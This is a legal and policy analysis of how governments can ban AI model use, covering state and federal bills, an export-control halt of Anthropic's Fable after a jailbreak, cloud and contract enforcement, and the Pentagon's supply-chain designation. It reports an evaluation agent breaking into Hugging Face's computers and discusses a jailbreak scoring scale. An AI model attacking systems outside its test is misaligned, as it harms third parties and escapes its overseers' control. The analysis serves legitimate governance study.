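New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed on the understanding that legislators would amend the law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments she approved on 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency and reporting.

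The one remaining bar on deployment is in the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't cover what the model can do. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which suggests that legislators wanted companies to file the form and didn't expect to shut any of them down.

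### The developer's own decision

A developer can withdraw its model without any legal finding, and officials can ask it to. They tried this with Anthropic on 12 June before sending the letter. Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, while officials considered security concerns. The law firm HSF Kramer relays these press reports and cautions that few details are public.

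Reports of the request appeared on 25 June, while Fable was off for everyone and a day before Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos again. OpenAI's first customers would have had much the same status as the Mythos organisations, but through an informal request rather than a legal exemption. Lutnick's exemption was in writing, with a list attached, whereas a request needs no stated grounds and leaves nothing for a court to review.

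HSF Kramer doubts that the executive order's pre-release scheme is voluntary when the government can impose export controls on a company that stays out. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, or it may have wanted to avoid what had just happened to its competitor. Either way, the public would see a company's decision about its own product, and nobody would have to defend the evidence for it.

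New York's law makes some decisions of this kind harder to reverse. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to deploy a model. The New York State Legislature's text lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a company that fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to withdraw a model after a universal jailbreak would risk a penalty if it kept the model in service. But the developer writes the promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping it vague.

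### A jailbreak without known harm

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable had caused no known harm when Lutnick acted. Under the Kill Switch bill, Homeland Security probably couldn't have ordered anything, because the emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred. Fable had answered a user's request, nobody had died, and the model hadn't hidden anything from its monitors. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the controls that companies might have to build. If criminals later used the jailbreak to cause $100 million of damage, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably act, because neither Anthropic nor its hosts would have intended the damage.

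Under the FRONTIER bill, the outcome might depend on two phrases that don't fit together well. The bill's exclusion for public information doesn't count other foundation models as a source, so GPT-5.5 wouldn't help Anthropic there. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", with no exception for foundation models. Anthropic could argue that the definition doesn't apply because anyone can buy the same help from OpenAI or download Kimi K2.7. The government would reply that this reading makes the exclusion's exception for foundation models pointless. Both readings are reasonable, and the sponsors could remove the conflict by using the same baseline in both places.

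The Secretary would also have to connect a few minor software flaws to a billion dollars of damage. That looks very hard on the public evidence, if the jailbreak was as Amazon reported it. It becomes easier if the jailbreak showed that Fable's guardrails might fail more widely and expose Mythos's abilities. A provisional order needs no technical assessment, so it could rest on that worry for a short time while somebody tested whether the worry was justified.

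In Europe, the same report could have prompted an alert and an evaluation, though under the Act's original timetable the Commission's enforcement powers only began to apply on 2 August. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill wouldn't have stopped Fable as long as Anthropic cooperated with the tests. New York's original prohibition might have applied if the jailbreak created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but the amended law wouldn't have. The remaining options were export control, which Lutnick used, and withdrawal by Anthropic, which the company refused.

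### Scoring a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic disagreed in June partly because they had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
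| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | One narrow target | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort an attack still needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known online |

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, since weaker models found the same flaws. It would probably score fairly low on ease, because Moussouris reported that the researchers needed several manual steps. Its breadth is less certain, since the technique exposed several flaws but only one led to exploit code. Its discoverability seems low too, although Amazon's researchers found the technique within days of launch.

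Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the four scores, and simply adding them would be misleading. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5. A well-known trick that unlocks nothing useful might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. A universal jailbreak that one laboratory has found, and that takes great skill to use, might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both sets of scores add up to 12 and multiply to 25, but the first case calls for no action, while the second could become an emergency if somebody published simple instructions. A rule for bans would need to set a minimum score for capability gain, below which the other three scores wouldn't count.

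The scale also counts weaker AI models among the existing tools it compares a model with, so a jailbreak that only reproduces what GPT-5.5 can do gets a low score. But the FRONTIER bill's exclusion for public information leaves weaker models out of the comparison. This difference would have to be resolved before the Commerce Secretary could adopt the scale as a published method under the bill.

The scale also would not settle Sacks's worry about what a gap in the guardrails might expose next, because it scores only what a jailbreak has already unlocked. The score therefore depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic would have a reason to stop testing its own model early, and a rival would have a reason to test it for longer.

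Anthropic's proposed responses are also much milder than a ban. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't name a score at which it would take the model down, so a government that wanted to use the scale as a trigger would have to choose its own.

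### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face's computers during an OpenAI evaluation. Breaking into another company's computers should make an emergency order easier to justify than a jailbreak did, but the Kill Switch bill might not allow one in this case because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The government could reply that the agent had left the controlled environment that red-teaming requires. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Kill Switch bill doesn't define or require to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could therefore concede that its evaluation was no longer red-teaming but argue that it was still a structured test.

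A better argument is that the break-in took place on the servers of a company that wasn't part of OpenAI's evaluation. The exclusion probably exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour in a test without risking a shutdown order every time they succeed, and that reason no longer applies once the agent attacks an outsider. A court could well agree, but the wording leaves OpenAI room to argue otherwise. The sponsors could settle the matter by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to the test.

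The Secretary would then need to show that the break-in was one of the listed incidents. Losses of $100 million would be enough. Otherwise, loss of control seems the closest fit, but it requires a goal that OpenAI didn't intend. If the agent was trying to pass the evaluation by a route nobody had foreseen, OpenAI could argue that it had intended the goal and only the method was wrong. The model was also unreleased, and the bill covers only systems offered to others. Even on a generous reading of the testing exclusion, the bill as introduced would probably not have let the Secretary stop this model.

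The FRONTIER bill fits this case better, because it covers internal use and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exemption for tests. OpenAI would also have had to report the break-in within 72 hours if it amounted to a loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. New York's definition counts a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that affected only computers would probably not qualify on that ground. To issue an order, the Commerce Secretary would still have to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which one intrusion into a software platform doesn't establish. But the Secretary could reasonably ask whether an agent that got into Hugging Face could also get into a power company, and an outside assessor could test whether it could.

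The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would classify the break-in as an adverse incident if the agent went beyond what its designers intended. But the classification would only guide what the programme studies, and OpenAI could continue deploying its models as long as it cooperated.

Export control law stopped Fable over a jailbreak with no known victims, but it would have done little about the OpenAI agent that had attacked a company. The law restricts what foreign persons receive, so OpenAI's American staff could have kept the agent running.

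### Amodei's blocking power and the danger of arbitrary use

Shortly before Fable's launch, Amodei published an open letter calling for regulation to block unsafe deployments of powerful models, according to HSF Kramer. On the day Anthropic lost the use of its own models, it still said that the government should be able to block deployments, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by S&P Global. On 30 June, Anthropic added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers, and that people who defend computer systems need certainty about their access to powerful models.

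Besides concern about the risks, developers have a commercial reason to want binding rules on use bans. A company that withdraws a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to a competitor that keeps selling a similar one. A rule that binds both companies removes that disadvantage. Developers also shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. In June, no neutral body was responsible for deciding whether Anthropic or the government was right about the jailbreak.

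Officials could use such a power against a company they dislike. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its technology. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the June order, but the letter gave no reasons, so it doesn't dispel the suspicion. At the July hearing, Jayapal warned of ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

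Hostile officials would still be a risk under a statute. The FRONTIER bill leaves the decision to one cabinet member, the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but appoints that person and may ignore the advice. It would be safer to let the Secretary act alone for a few weeks, then require an independent assessor to agree in writing before a final order. The licensed assessors aren't ideal for this because developers hire them. A standing panel of experts, like the one that can alert Europe's AI Office, would be less exposed to pressure from clients, though it would need staff and computing power to run its own tests.

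Refusing to create the power wouldn't prevent arbitrary bans, because officials can already use export law, as they did in June. Amodei's case is therefore the better one, provided the new power replaces this use of export law. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. But this rule would apply only if catastrophic risk was the government's reason for acting. An official could send the same letter again and cite the diversion of technology to foreign intelligence services, or give no reason at all, as Lutnick did. To have the letter set aside under section 8, the developer would first have to prove that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

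## Reaching cloud hosts, resellers and software built on the model

Commerce Secretary Lutnick addressed his letter of 12 June only to Anthropic, but downstream companies stopped offering Fable 5 the same day. GitHub suspended the model throughout Copilot, citing Anthropic's announcement to customers as the reason and mentioning no order to GitHub.

An order binds the company it names. Other companies follow if a second law or a contract requires them to, or if they depend on the named company and have nothing left to sell once it complies. GitHub depended on its hosts in this way. AWS was in a stronger position because it ran its own copy of Fable in Bedrock.

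It is unclear whether the letter bound AWS. Lutnick required only Anthropic to get a licence, and AWS is an American company that already had its copy. If AWS had kept serving a customer in Paris, the government could have argued that Anthropic was still providing the model through AWS, or that AWS was helping Anthropic break the export regulations, which is an offence in itself. Nobody had to test either argument. According to a machine-written AWS digest of product news, customers lost both models on Bedrock as well as on the AWS route that Anthropic runs. AWS may have acted at Anthropic's request or on its own lawyers' advice.

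### Who can stop Claude on each cloud

A cloud company may sell a model without running it, or run a model that another company sells. AWS runs Bedrock, so it can stop the model there. Anthropic runs the Claude Platform, so AWS can refuse its own customers access to the model on that platform but can't stop it.

Anthropic also runs the inference in Microsoft Foundry, and Microsoft names it as the company behind the service-level agreement on reliability. Microsoft's documentation also describes Anthropic as the seller, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), although the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill. A customer who buys Claude through Foundry is therefore buying it from Anthropic, and an order to Anthropic covers her.

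Google's arrangement is less clear because Google Cloud calls Claude a "third-party managed" model, which could mean that Anthropic operates it or only that Anthropic made it. In either case, Google can refuse requests, because customers send them to Google's endpoints (the internet addresses where its service receives them) without setting up a server.

| Route to Claude | Effect of an order to Anthropic alone | Effect of an order to the cloud company alone |
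|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS's copy can keep running until AWS acts | Bedrock stops |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The service stops | AWS customers lose access |
| Google Cloud | Uncertain | Google's customers lose access |
| Microsoft Foundry, either hosting option | The service stops | Foundry customers lose access |

An order to one cloud company leaves the model available from other hosts. An order to AWS would also have to cover every region, because switching off Bedrock's copy in Virginia leaves the one in Frankfurt running. The weights would remain on AWS's systems after inference stopped, so an official worried about theft would also need to order AWS to delete them or store them securely.

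### Cutting supply at the developer

The simplest method is to order the developer to stop providing the model, so that cloud hosts, resellers and software built on it lose access too. This was fast in June, when the shutdown came less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. The government did not need a list of Anthropic's customers or legal power over them.

The method is also indiscriminate. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that the pause had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee. The order didn't cover the American customers.

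Cutting off supply can enforce a use ban only if the developer controls the supply. A developer that had licensed its weights to ten hosts and ran no servers of its own could do little more than write to the hosts. Their contracts would determine what they then had to do.

### Passing the ban down by contract

A flow-down clause requires a customer to put the same duty into contracts with its own customers. For example, Anthropic could require AWS to stop serving a model when notified, AWS could require the same of GitHub, and GitHub could require it of an insurance company that uses Copilot.

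Developers have kept some contractual control over their models on other companies' clouds, including a say in which customers can use them. *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that Google offered Claude 3 Haiku under licence from Anthropic and on Anthropic's terms of service. Customers had to fill in a request form, and Google shared information from it with Anthropic, which decided whether to approve them. The thread concerns a much older generation of Claude, and Google may have changed the procedure since.

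These clauses add little to a total ban on a hosted model once the host has stopped serving it, but they could be more useful for a partial ban. In June, an employer could have found out which of its staff were foreign, while Anthropic, AWS and GitHub could not. If Anthropic's contracts had already required every business customer to switch off a model for foreign staff within an hour of notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some American employees. It couldn't have negotiated such terms with thousands of companies on a Friday evening. Even with the terms in place, Anthropic would have had to rely on each employer's word, and would have risked criminal penalties if an employer was wrong.

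A chain of contracts can also be slow. If each company has 24 hours to pass on a notice, and the notice goes from the developer to the cloud host, then to the integrator and then to the integrator's customers, those customers may not receive it until two days after the developer sent it. That is too late for an emergency. A drafter could avoid the delay by requiring the developer to publish the notice and making it bind everyone at once.

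The main weakness of these contracts is enforcement. The government isn't a party to them and usually can't sue under them. The developer can sue only its own customer, which may be its largest, and would struggle to prove that it lost anything when a company three steps away used a model for an extra week. It can threaten to cut off the customer's access to other models, but it may prefer to overlook the breach, just as it can waive its acceptable use policy.

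When a government is the customer, it can write the clause itself. The US government did this in its purchasing rules in 2018 for products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Contractors could not supply these products to federal agencies, had to report any they found, and had to put the same terms in their subcontracts. The 2026 notice on DeepSeek also covers products that other firms built with its models, and it would need similar terms to reach an agency's software suppliers. Such terms bind only companies that want government business, and only for work under those contracts.

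### The "covered entity" test

A statute can avoid these problems by placing the duty directly on hosts. The US House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch bill does this for some of them. The press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty on "developers", but the bill's definition of a covered entity doesn't depend on who trained the model. A company must meet three conditions:

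1. It operates the covered technology, or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to a third party through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill requires all of these conditions, though some press reports have treated them as alternatives. It defines a covered entity as one that "satisfies the following requirements", whereas a covered incident is "any of the following". Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also presents the conditions as all required. A company is exempt if it operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

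Suppose four commercial firms made money last year from the same model, which cost enough to train to fall under the bill.

| Firm and its revenue from the model | Operates it or a system containing it | Offers it to third parties | Earned $500 million | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, $8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud platform, $3 billion | Yes, if it runs the inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
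| SaaS firm, $40 million | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Reseller, $6 million | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |

The developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, so the bill clearly covers it. If it left all the inference to cloud companies and collected royalties, it might fall outside the bill, because it would no longer operate the model. That would be odd, since the bill's sponsors present it as a duty on developers.

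The cloud platform qualifies if it runs the model as AWS runs Claude in Bedrock, even though it trained nothing. If it works like Foundry, the answer depends on whether a catalogue with a login and a billing system is "a system that incorporates" the model. It also depends on how the platform counts its money. Suppose customers pay it $3 billion, but it collects most of this for the developer and keeps a 15% commission. Its own revenue is then

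$3 billion × 0.15 = $450 million,

which is below the threshold. The bill refers to "gross revenue" without specifying whether money collected for somebody else counts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this in the yearly update of the definition.

The SaaS firm sells accounting software with the model built in, so it operates a system that incorporates the model and arguably makes the model available to its customers. But it earned less than a tenth of the required revenue, so the bill doesn't cover it. If the cloud platform bought the firm, their revenues would count together, and the bill would probably cover the same product.

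The reseller passes its customers' requests to the cloud platform and adds a margin. It might not operate anything, and its revenue of $6 million a year is far too small to meet the revenue condition. If meeting one condition were enough, the reseller would have to maintain the ability to stop inference on servers it has never controlled, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The revenue test exempts small firms, which usually can't keep the model running anyway. The most serious gap is a small host with its own copy of the weights. For example, a specialist cloud company that earned $300 million from the model could serve thousands of customers, and the Secretary couldn't order it to stop. The Secretary could try to lower the revenue threshold through the yearly update, but not in the middle of an emergency.

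Even among covered companies, an order binds only "the covered entity at issue". The Secretary's safest way to stop both the developer and the cloud platform would be to name both. The company that receives the order must preserve the weights and operational records, and notify the model's operators and users as far as practicable. The SaaS firm would therefore learn of the ban, but the notice wouldn't oblige it to do anything. If another host still offered the model, the firm could legally move there. The firm also couldn't appeal under the bill, because only the covered entity can ask the Secretary or the appeals court to review the order.

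The FRONTIER bill reaches fewer hosts because its suspensions apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. AWS could receive a suspension order for one of its own models but apparently not for Claude. The sponsors could fix this by letting the Commerce Secretary name any company that runs the banned weights, regardless of how much it earns from them.

### TikTok and Kaspersky

Congress has already used duties on intermediaries against one product. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the US market. The Act did not prohibit anyone from using TikTok. It prohibited app stores and other marketplaces from distributing, maintaining or updating the app for users in the United States, and prohibited internet hosting companies from enabling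 others to do so. A company that disobeyed risked a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who got access as a result. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban began. TikTok went dark in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Donald Trump, who was about to take office, then promised to delay enforcement and protect the companies from liability. TikTok came back on 19 January with the help of its hosting companies. Apple and Google did not restore it to their stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to assure them they would face no penalties. Trump kept extending the delay until a joint venture under American control took over the US business in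 January 2026.

The duty on intermediaries worked at first because a few large companies wouldn't risk penalties of that size. After about a day it stopped working, although the statute hadn't changed. The hosting companies accepted a president-elect's promise, while Apple and Google wanted it in writing. A use ban that relies on the Attorney General to enforce it would have the same weakness, and cautious hosts wouldn't know how long the government would hold off on enforcement.

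A similar clause for AI models would cover AWS as a hosting company and might cover a model catalogue as a marketplace. It would fit an integrator such as GitHub less well, because GitHub doesn't host Claude and a menu in a coding assistant isn't much like an app store. This probably wouldn't matter if every host obeyed, because the integrator would have no model to call.

The Commerce Department took a different approach to Kaspersky in June 2024, prohibiting it from supplying antivirus software and related services to Americans under rules based on an emergency order about foreign threats to information technology. Kaspersky could not sign new US customers from 20 July and had to stop sending updates on 29 September. The prohibition also covered reselling the software and integrating it into other companies' products. People who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty, although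 antivirus software soon becomes unsafe without updates.

Resellers and integrators therefore had about 100 days from the announcement to find another supplier, while Fable's had less than five hours. A long transition makes sense for a product that the government distrusts because of its maker's nationality, but if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, the attacks could continue during the transition. A drafter could combine the two approaches by barring new customers immediately and giving named essential services longer to switch.

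Intermediaries obeyed the Kaspersky ban, but it also left many users with a replacement they had not chosen. Kaspersky arranged for another company, Pango, to take over its American customers. In September 2024, many of them found that their Kaspersky program had removed itself and installed Pango's UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the transfer, but some complained that they hadn't expected new security software to install itself.

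### Identifying cloud customers

A host can obey a ban on certain customers only if it knows who they are. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, a procedure known as a know-your-customer check. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run similar checks on their foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

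The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have required such checks by statute. Cloud providers dealing with foreign persons would have had to collect at least the customer's name, any internet address, the place of use and the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer). They would also have had to keep this information and report customers who might threaten national security. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

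These checks would have helped enforce the June order less than they seem to. The Romney bill covered cloud services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". That would include a Chinese company renting bare servers to run its own model, but probably not a customer who selects Claude on Bedrock and sends it text, because AWS has already chosen and installed the software. The bill also counted anyone in the United States as a US person, so it wouldn't have required a check on a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, even though Lutnick's letter covered him.

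Each check also covers only the provider's direct customer. AWS could verify that GitHub is an American company without learning anything about the millions of people behind its requests. The proposal to extend checks to resellers would have reached one step further, but a use ban based on nationality would have to reach the individual user. The Romney bill's list is useful for a ban on particular companies, however, because information on beneficial ownership could expose a banned laboratory that had opened an account through a shell company in Singapore.

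The Romney bill contains another drafting mistake. It would have let an Under Secretary of Commerce prohibit the deployment of a dangerous model, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly disobeyed. But it defined "deploy" as something the model's developer does, so a prohibition apparently would not have stopped a cloud company from continuing to offer a copy it already had.

### When a model disappears from a product

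An integrator usually gets plenty of warning before it loses a model. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that six models would leave Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each, giving customers a month to test the alternatives. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In June, Anthropic told users of its own products that new sessions would run on their default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, and that sessions already using Fable would end with an error, am.ee reported. API requests to Fable failed, and Anthropic advised integrators to move to other models.

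GitLab's *Duo* (2026), the company's record of the incident, reports that Fable was still on the menu in GitLab's chat assistant on 13 June and that everyone who chose it got an error. GitLab's monitoring showed sustained high error rates, and its engineers released a fix that removed Fable from the service. Users had to choose another model by hand, so nobody could have mistaken another model's answer for Fable's.

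Many programs avoid such errors by switching automatically to another model, which is sensible during an ordinary fault. When Fable had trouble on 16 July, an average of only 1.4% of Copilot's requests to it failed, and users could choose another model or an "Auto" setting, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). A program that retried a failed request had a good chance of success. Under a ban, retrying won't work once the host has stopped serving the model, and may be illegal while the host still serves it.

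Suppose an insurer's claims software sends each request to Fable on Anthropic's servers, tries Fable on Bedrock if that fails, and uses Opus 4.8 as a last resort. If Anthropic complies with an order banning Fable at 6 pm and AWS complies at 9 pm, the software will automatically send every request to Fable on Bedrock for those three hours, without anyone at the insurer having decided to evade the order. To prevent this, the engineers have to block Fable under every name and on every host before the software chooses a fallback, which means keeping a list of all the names that lead to the same weights.

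Once both hosts have stopped, the software switches to Opus 4.8. If it doesn't tell anyone, the insurer may not notice for weeks that a different model is handling its claims. Suppose Fable sorted 96% of past claims correctly in the insurer's tests and Opus 4.8 manages 93%. At 5,000 claims a day, the difference is

5,000 × (0.96 − 0.93) = 150 extra mistakes a day.

The insurer might accept that for two weeks if it knew. It might also have promised a regulator or customer that it would test any new model before using it.

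Some integrators may have automatic fallback without having designed it. Anthropic's software kits for several programming languages include code that can switch models when Fable refuses a request, according to Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial digest. A refusal is easy to miss because the server marks the exchange as successful and reports the refusal in a separate field, as the AWS digest explains. A request to a banned model returns an error instead. Integrators therefore have to check for both, and testing fallback in one case doesn't show how the software will behave in the other.

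After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for Fable and Mythos in model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, in both test and live systems. An alias is a name such as "latest" that a provider can point at a new model, so a company might have been using Fable without choosing it. The firm also told companies to ask whether their software suppliers could still be sending requests to a suspended model, and to check customer commitments and data rules before switching to a substitute. It advised them to record when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one.

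Those records should include the model that actually answered each request, as well as the one the software asked for. Without that detail, the insurer couldn't tell which claims to check again, or show an investigator that it had stopped using Fable. (Its records would still depend on the host naming the model truthfully.)

Where a worse answer can do real harm, as with claims or medical advice, the software should stop until a person approves the substitute. In a general chat assistant, automatic fallback is reasonable if the user sees a notice. Even if the developer offers an older model as a backup, as the Kill Switch bill suggests, the integrator has to adapt its instructions, test the results and decide whether its product is good enough to keep running.

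## Enforcing a ban against users

A government can also enforce a use ban against a model's users. It can legally require them to comply and punish those who don't, or it can have the provider check who its users are and turn away anyone the ban covers. The Pentagon used the first method against Claude in early 2026. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called for the second, but Anthropic couldn't carry it out because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

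A legal duty doesn't require anyone to identify users in real time, but it depends heavily on their honesty. Checks by the provider can stop people who would ignore the law, if the evidence behind the checks is good enough.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on military use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

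On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out the technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have barred a company that supplies food to an army base from using Claude to plan its menus.

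Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for other agencies. Homeland Security leaders later ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users. An agency can do this quickly because it runs its own network and knows who its staff are.

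Hegseth then put the Pentagon's ban into legal form by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier that it thinks might compromise its systems. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that he made one designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and another under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices and commands 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future defence contracts.

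A duty on users was probably the only practical way to ban the Pentagon's own version of the model, Claude Gov. Once Anthropic has supplied that model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. An order to Anthropic like the one in June would therefore have left Claude Gov running.

### What contractors have to show

Contractors' duties come from clauses in their contracts. Two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, may require a company to find out where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, directly or indirectly, and report this to the government. The company may also have to stop this use if the Pentagon tells it to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Officials and main contractors can also ask for signed certifications. Mayer Brown (2026)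 warned in March that main contractors might pass the restriction on to their subcontractors.

Suppose a company maintains radar software for the Pentagon. If its programmers use Claude on that software, the company has to report the use and may have to stop it. If its marketing staff use Claude to write brochures for airlines, the restriction probably doesn't apply, because it covers work done "as part of the performance of the contract". Use by the payroll office is harder to classify, since that office pays the radar engineers along with everyone else. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects administrative uses like this to need case-by-case assessment.

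A subcontractor's testing tool might also call Claude without the company knowing, and the company's software may include code that Claude wrote last year. Removing Claude from a network doesn't remove that code, and nobody can reliably tell from finished code which model wrote it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

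The government relies mostly on contractors to disclose their use of a banned model. It can ask for purchase records and network logs, but neither will show that a programmer asked Claude a question on his own phone. Anthropic can't report on the use of Claude Gov either, because it doesn't see how the Pentagon uses the model. The main deterrent is the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly gives a false certification may have to pay three times the government's losses.

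Fear of such penalties can make companies give up more than the law requires. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100%.

### Two courts disagree

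Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court because the statutes provide for different kinds of review. It won one case and has so far lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
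| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Position in early December | Blocked by an injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers only certain sensitive systems, so Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled against eight civilian agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Claude. But she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

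The appeals court never suspended the FASCSA designation and upheld it in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law doesn't treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reproduce an ABC News report.

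The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary and FASCSA doesn't. But they also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court found no causal connection. Lin's finding is more convincing. Hegseth announced the designation, and complained about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", before his department had written the four-page memo meant to justify it. Two days after the date on the memo, its author told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

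The Pentagon has a legitimate worry that a supplier that disapproves of a military use could train its next model to refuse it, and that tests might not reveal the change. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one for calling the supplier a security risk, since every developer could do the same and most publish some restrictions on use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills would now count as a security risk too.

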